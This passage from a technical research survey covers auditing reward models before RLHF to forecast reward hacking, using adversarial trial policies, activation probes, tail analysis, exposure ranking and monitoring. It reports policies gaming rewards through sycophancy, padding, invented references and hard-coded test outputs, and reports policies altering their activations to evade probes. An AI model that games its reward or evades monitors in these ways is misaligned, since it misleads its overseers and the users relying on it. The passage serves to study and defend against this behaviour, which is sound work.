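| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
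| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA kept nearly all of the helpfulness that PPO gained, with little of the sycophancy. Results for two other base models were similar.

Beigi and colleagues attribute ARA's lead over Adv-RM to exploits, such as flattery, that both of Adv-RM's reward models share. The table only partly supports this plausible explanation. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, which tests the value of the exploits themselves, beat Adv-RM by 4.5 points on sycophancy and 4.1 on code. The larger part of ARA's lead, 6.7 points on sycophancy and 13.9 on code, came from using the classifier during policy training. The paper does not report how much Adv-RM's two reward models disagreed on those exploits.

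Exploits also transferred between tasks. Training a Hacker only to game code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one on sycophancy raised the rate at which it gamed the tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. A trial run on one kind of prompt can therefore reveal a risk on others. The classifier transferred less evenly. Its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and code, which is close to guessing. An auditor would need separate trial runs for code.

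### Forecast or filter

ARA trains its classifier before the main run, so Beigi and colleagues could have used it to forecast reward hacking, but they used it only as a filter. They did not check whether an ordinary policy learned the same exploits the Hacker found, or rank several reward models by how easily the Hacker exploited them. The filtered runs cannot show what the original reward would have led to, because the policy no longer trains on it.

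The evidence that h contains useful information is stronger. Among 1,000 responses with high proxy rewards, half genuine and half exploits, the Auditor's average A was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. But the Auditor had trained on the Hacker's exploits and GPT-4 had not. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the text of the same examples.

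Using ARA to forecast reward hacking would take little extra work. Whoever runs the audit would group the Hacker's exploits by type, count how often each occurs, and write down the expected order before training an ordinary policy on the unfiltered reward. The same run could also be used to test whether the Auditor, applied to best-of-n winners from the starting policy, flags the prompts on which that policy later hacks.

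### Optimising against an internal signal

A detector that works before training may fail once a policy earns reward for evading it. Wong and colleagues tested this with probes on the policy's own activations, penalising responses that the probes flagged. The policies first learned hacks that the probes already misclassified. Later, the policies' activations changed so that the probes gave lower scores even to the same text.

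A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it held up. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping correct labels. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because a policy can learn the systematic errors of a real detector but not random errors.

There is also evidence that such signals can survive. A probe fitted to hacks from three unmonitored runs suppressed hacking much better than one fitted to other data, which is another reason to do trial runs. Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them prevented the change in activations, but some policies still exploited the probe's existing mistakes.

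ARA's classifier reads the reward model, whose weights stay fixed, so the policy can change h only by writing different text. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a similar design for reducing false claims, with probes that read a frozen base model instead of the model in training. Changing the text may still be enough to evade the classifier, since every exploit of a frozen reward model works that way. In runs with a KL penalty, ARA's frozen classifier held up against the policies trained on its filtered reward, but this does not show how it would fare in a much longer run.

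An audit that only predicts exploitation avoids most of this problem, because the policy gets no reward for changing the prediction. The problem returns if developers retrain a reward model until it does well on the audit, or choose the best scorer from many candidates. They may then select a reward model that passes the audit but is still exploitable. Reserving one attack or signal for the final check would reduce this risk.

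### Extreme scores that a short search misses

How much a short search can reveal depends on how quickly high scores become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential decay in x, as x⁻³ does. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

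They prove that if the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL from the starting policy as close to zero as one likes. If the heavy tail comes from the error, that policy need be no better than the starting one. The construction raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to 1/t, which adds at least about 1 to the average score. The table shows the KL this takes for two tails:

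| Threshold t | KL if P(score > t) = t⁻³ | KL if P(score > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, raising the threshold gives at least the same gain for less KL, so a KL penalty offers little protection. Raising the threshold does not reduce the KL with the exponential tail.

The same difference determines what a trial run can miss. If scores are normal, the highest of 1,000 is typically 3.2 standard deviations above average and the highest of 10 million is 5.3, so a small sample gives a fair idea of the highest score in a large one. With the t⁻³ tail, the highest of 1,000 is typically 11 and the highest of 10 million is about 240. A response scoring above 100 occurs once in a million. At that rate, a trial run of 300 steps with 256 responses each has about a 7% chance of drawing one, while a main run that samples 10 million responses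 would draw about ten. Once the policy has produced such a response, training can make that response more common.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier. Because sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, they also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring text. The best result scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. They found no sign of a heavy tail, but say that a stronger search might.

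A yes-or-no judge avoids extreme scores, and GRPO can limit the damage they do because its group normalisation caps the advantage of any response. But an extremely high score still leaves all the other responses in its group with nearly the same negative advantage, whatever their quality.

A light tail does not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that gold reward keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. But real errors are seldom independent of quality. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only responses of middling quality have any error, so the highest scores go mostly to those responses. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. An auditor who finds a light tail should still check the quality of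 the top-scoring responses.

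## Putting the audit together and acting on the result

Trial runs take far more compute than reading hidden states, so an auditor would normally read the hidden states first and use the results to plan the later steps.

| Step | Output | Cost | Skip it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather the reward model, starting policy, training prompts, preference pairs and gold measure | A list of predictions to make and how to score each one | Staff time | Never |
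| 2. Sample reference responses | A few thousand responses with their scores and h | About 5% of the responses in a short training run | Recent samples from the same policy and prompts exist |
| 3. Measure geometry and uncertainty | Outlier share, pair distances and confidence widths | One pass through the reward model per response | There is no similar reward model to compare with |
| 4. Test known biases | w·v for each bias and kind of prompt | At most 5 seconds per pair | Never |
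| 5. Search for unlisted biases | Features ranked by w·d_i | 8 to 24 GPU-hours per layer | Known biases explain the highest scores |
| 6. Estimate exposure | Expected order of exploits | Little beyond step 2 | Never |
| 7. Run small trials | Exploits that a policy actually learns | About 14 GPU-hours per run for a small policy | The main run is as small as a trial |
| 8. Record the prediction and decide | A dated forecast, and a decision to start, fix or delay | Staff time | Never |

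The running times for steps 4 and 5 come from *reward-lens*, which timed an 8-billion-parameter reward model on one A100 GPU. Projecting the hidden states onto w after every layer took about 5 seconds per pair, so 600 matched pairs would take 50 minutes, though a bias test needs only the last layer. A full patching pass took about 30 minutes per pair, so the same 600 pairs would take 300 hours. Patching therefore makes sense only for a few pairs where developers need to know which component causes a bias.

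The sampling figure comes from Lyu and colleagues, who sampled 4,000 responses per starting policy and prompt set, about 5% of the number in one training run. Their audits took about 12 hours on a small GPU, while a main training run took 4.8 hours on a much larger one.

An auditor who is short of compute should drop step 5 first. Step 3 takes little compute, but nobody has shown that its measurements predict exploitation, so a good result in step 3 doesn't justify skipping steps 4, 6 and 7.

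### A worked audit

The models and numbers in this example are invented. Developers plan to train an assistant to answer research questions. They have a new 8-billion-parameter reward model and an older one with the same base model and training recipe. The auditor samples four responses to each of 1,000 prompts and finds that scores for responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points.

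In the matched pairs, adding invented references to an answer raises its score by 2.4 points, which looks concerning even though the geometry looks reassuring. Among the best-of-64 winners, 1.3% are outliers by Mahalanobis distance, compared with 1.2% for the older reward model.

To find out which signal is right, the auditor has people check 200 winners with similar proxy rewards, half with references and half without. They judge 31 of the 100 answers with references to be bad, compared with 9 of the 100 without, so the bias test was right. Many ordinary answers cite real sources, so invented references move h in a direction that already varies a lot, and the outlier test misses them.

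The auditor then ranks the patterns by propensity times advantage:

| Pattern | Points added (w·v) | Share of responses | Advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 1.0 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Invented references | 2.4 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Self-endorsement | 3.0 | 0.05% | 1.2 | 0.0006 |

Ranking the behaviors by product reverses their ranking by w·v. The auditor therefore expects padding to spread first. Invented references should follow, because they are common enough to be sampled and earn more reward than padding. Self-endorsement may not appear in a run of 300 steps.

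In all three trial runs with a smaller policy, padding rises from 20% to at least 60%, and invented references pass 8% in two of them. The auditor records a forecast that, in the main run, padding will be the first pattern to rise by five percentage points and invented references will have a 70% chance of exceeding 10% by step 300. The developers consider invented references unacceptable and decide to retrain the reward model. The forecast can then be tested only if someone also trains a policy against the original reward model as a control.

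### False alarms

The 2% share in this example needs a reliable count. Suppose the auditor uses a detector that reads h, catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of other responses. Of 1,000 responses, 20 are exploits and 980 are not:

- real exploits flagged: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- false alarms: 0.05 × 980 = 49

The detector flags 65 responses, and only 16 of them, about a quarter, are real exploits. Taking the flags at face value would put the share of exploits at 6.5% instead of 2%. The auditor can correct for this if the detector's error rates are known:

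(0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

However, the number of flags varies by chance, so this estimate has a 95% range of roughly 0 to 4%. Reading the 65 flagged responses gives a more precise answer.

The problem is much worse for rarer exploits. Lyu and colleagues measured a natural rate of 19 in 174,760 responses. At that rate, the same detector would flag about 8,750 of those responses, and about 15 of the flags would be correct.

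If a second detector with the same error rates also had to flag each response, about 13 real exploits and 2 false alarms would remain. This assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes, which two statistics computed from the same h probably don't. It works better to use the detector where exploits are common, such as on the highest-scoring responses from a trial run. If 30% of those responses are exploits and the error rates stay the same, 87% of the flagged ones will be exploits.

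### Forecasting what a fix will do

After fixing a flaw, developers need to know whether the policy will simply exploit another one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, show how to estimate this from about 16 responses per prompt, scored by both the old and the new reward model. With Δr for the new score minus the old one, the amount of any feature f in the policy's responses should change by approximately

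κ × Cov(f, Δr)

where the covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. Early in training, κ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

Suppose the developers in the example retrain their reward model, and four responses to one prompt change as follows:

| Response | Invented references | Unsourced statistics | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
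| 1 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | +1.5 |

The covariance between a feature f and the change in score Δr is −1.25 for invented references and +0.75 for unsourced statistics. The fix works against invented references, but the policy should start to produce more unsourced statistics. If developers edit only the reward head, changing its weights from w to w_new, then Cov(f, Δr) equals (w_new − w)·Cov(f, h), where h is the hidden state. The auditor can therefore compute the forecast for any such edit from stored hidden states.

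To test the forecast, Wang, Zhang and colleagues built eight reward models with altered rewards for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained six 1.7-billion-parameter policies against each one and against an unaltered control, for a total of 54 runs. The main analysis left out two of the reward models because they led to answers that ran to the length limit. For the other six, the forecast gave a consistent direction for 20 changes in the features, and all 20 went in that direction. With one κ fitted per feature, the forecast also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length.

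A forecast based on deleting each feature and rescoring the response, much like a matched-pair test, explained only 50%. It missed almost all of the change in length, because raising the reward for headings also raised the scores of the longer answers that contain them. Testing features one at a time can also understate a bias. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three together lowered it by 0.49.

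Replacing f with the gold reward forecasts whether quality will improve, but only over the short term. The researchers also forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward, and this forecast ranked the six altered reward models almost correctly over steps 20 to 30 (rank correlation 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the order had largely reversed (−0.77), so a 30-step trial would have picked the wrong fix. The reversal also occurred under GRPO, but not with any of three other reward models trained on more data.

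The late rise in the gap was largest where the policy had moved farthest. The policy moved farthest after cuts in the reward for headings, which it already used heavily. A fix that removes the reward for something the policy does often may therefore need a longer trial than other fixes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues advise recomputing the covariance at a checkpoint during training.

### Choosing a response

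The choice depends on where the flaw lies and how well the developers can recognise it.

| Response | When it fits | Evidence that the flaw has not moved |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the reward model | Good and bad answers have nearly the same h, or the preference data contain the bias | Covariance forecast for every listed pattern, and an attack not used in retraining |
| Edit the reward head | One direction captures the bias on all kinds of prompts | No reversed preference, and stable gold reward in best-of-n on two starting policies |
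| Mask a pattern | A program can recognise it exactly | Exposure of the remaining patterns, and a trial with the mask in place |
| Change the prompts | Exploits cluster on certain prompts | A trial on the new prompts, with gold reward measured on the old ones too |
| Monitor more closely | The remaining harm is small and reversible | A detector tested on exploits from trial runs, plus random gold checks |
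| Delay the run | Trials disagree, or the gold measure is unreliable | A stated condition for ending the delay |

Fixes that target a single pattern are the most likely to replace one problem with another. HARVE's head edit reversed the reward model's response to the flaws it targeted, and when Lyu and colleagues masked one exploit, a second soon emerged.

Counting bad answers is not enough to decide which prompts to remove. Deng and colleagues also used their simulator to rank prompts by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one spreads to other prompts. The example responses for the top three prompts took shortcuts such as returning hard-coded outputs. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first than ordinary wrong code, but it eventually dominated training.

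For monitoring, frequent checks seem to work better than severe penalties. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for some training responses, and subtracted a fine if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set amount. Raising the share of responses checked from 2% to 20%, while lowering the fine to match, raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points. Rare checks with large fines barely helped. Random checks worked as well as targeted ones, and with targeted checks, slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold for a check. With 512 responses per step, checking 20% requires about 100 gold scores per step, so the gold measure has to be automated.

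Developers can also monitor the policy's activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested this on models fine-tuned with varying shares of hacking examples. The monitor's F1 score was 0.76 to 0.96, measured against GPT-4o's judgments. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks caught. It depends on how common hacks are, so it could be much lower early in a run, when hacks may be rarer.

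### The distortion index

A more general way to predict where a policy will go wrong comes from economics. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat the policy as a worker with limited effort to divide among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures. Let u_i be how much people value quality i, m_i how much the reward model rewards it, and λ the degree to which the reward drives the policy's behaviour. The distortion index is

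D_i = λ(m_i/u_i) + (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.8 and made-up weights:

| Quality | Valued (u) | Rewarded (m) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant tone | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Honesty about uncertainty | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |

The policy is likely to put too much effort into tone and too little into honesty. The auditor can rank the qualities without knowing λ, because the order depends only on m_i/u_i.

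Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they should, and that the total value to people falls. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since the model already gives unmeasured qualities less weight relative to their value than measured ones. They also wrongly state that a measured quality gets too much effort exactly when D is above 1. Suppose people value three qualities equally, at 1/3 each, and the reward model gives the first two a weight of 0.3 and ignores the third. The first two have a D of 0.92 but still get too much effort, because they receive the effort withdrawn from the third. It is therefore safer to use the index to rank qualities than to treat 1 as a threshold.

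Wang and Huang propose obtaining m_i by differentiating the reward with respect to each quality. Text has no coordinate for accuracy or honesty, so an auditor would need matched pairs. The natural estimate of m_i is then w·v for each quality. The theory also leaves out propensity, so it cannot predict which exploit a policy will reach first. They leave empirical tests to future work.

The version in *reward-lens* uses score gaps on test pairs instead of activations. A high value means that the reward model barely responds to a quality, whereas in the theory such a quality has a low D. The software rescales the gaps so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, then combines the results for each quality into a coverage between 0 and 1. It divides each coverage by the highest coverage of any quality and subtracts the result from 1.

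Suppose the score gaps are 4 points for correctness, 3 for clarity and 2 for honesty, with one test pair each. The index values are then 0, 0.5 and 1. Honesty gets the worst possible value, even though a 2-point gap gives the honest answer an 88% chance of being preferred. A quality with no test pairs also gets 1, whatever the reward model does. A reward model that strongly overvalues length would get a low value for length, because its score gap is large.

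The author of *reward-lens* proposed a direct test of the index but had not run it:

1. Train a reward model with one quality, such as honesty, deliberately left out.
2. Compute the index and name the quality it predicts will decline.
3. Train a policy against the reward model with PPO and check whether that quality declines.

The test pairs would have to cover the omitted quality, or the index would identify it automatically. A single success would prove little, because a random guess among five qualities is right one time in five. Leaving out each quality in turn would give five tests, and guessing would get at least four right less than 1% of the time. The researcher would also need a control policy, trained with no quality left out, because some qualities may decline anyway.

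### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have scored several reward models from their activations before training and then checked which exploits policies learned from each one. MRMBench compared probe results from ten reward models with the quality of the trained policies, but did not examine exploits.

The closest match is the study by Wang, Du and colleagues, which used scores instead of activations. They trained policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, with the same accuracy on held-out pairs (79.8%). They then asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, and asked ordinary factual questions:

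| Policy | Reward model | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model scored the two equally on the Qwen policy's answers. Comparing these scores could therefore have distinguished the two reward models, while comparing their accuracy could not. But the Llama model's equal scores would not have predicted that the Qwen policy would learn to avoid answering.

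Both reward models also failed to penalise answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion, but this sycophancy did not grow during training. Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that policies learn behaviours that a reward model scores more highly, while flaws it only fails to penalise persist without spreading. Best-of-n would have missed one important exploit. Formatting accounted for 35% of the undeserved reward in the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, but for none under best-of-n.

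They plan to release their reward models, so other researchers could check whether w·v for invented details separates them before training. But two reward models are far too few to validate a ranking. *CriticHack* (2026) similarly predicts which outcomes training will amplify in robots, using the formula for the optimal policy under a drift penalty, and then tests the prediction with reinforcement learning. It does not use activations either.

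### Who can run an audit

What an auditor can do depends on access:

| Access | Possible steps |
|---|---|
| Reward model's weights, starting policy and training prompts | The whole audit |
| Reward model's scores, starting policy and training prompts | Matched pairs, best-of-n, exposure, forecasts of fixes and, with enough queries, trial runs |
| Trained policy only | Tests for exploits it has already learned |

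Access to scores alone rules out distances between hidden states, sparse autoencoders and forecasts of head edits that nobody has yet made.

As *reward-lens* points out, the reward models in frontier laboratories' training pipelines are closed to any tool that needs weights, so only the laboratories' staff, or outsiders they give access to, can run the whole audit on them. Auditing an open reward model as a substitute would reveal little, since the attacks Adv-RM found transferred weakly or not at all between reward models. A laboratory could instead run an outside auditor's code on its own machines and return only the statistics.

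Published research does not show whether laboratories already audit their reward models' activations. The experiments on hidden states used reward models with public weights or models the researchers trained themselves. Deng and colleagues worked at Google Research, but they used open Qwen3 models and forecast hacking from behaviour. A laboratory might have good reason to keep a list of exploits private, because policies can learn exploits from text that describes them. It could still publish a cryptographic hash of its forecast before training and show the forecast to an outside auditor afterwards, which would prove that nobody had changed it.
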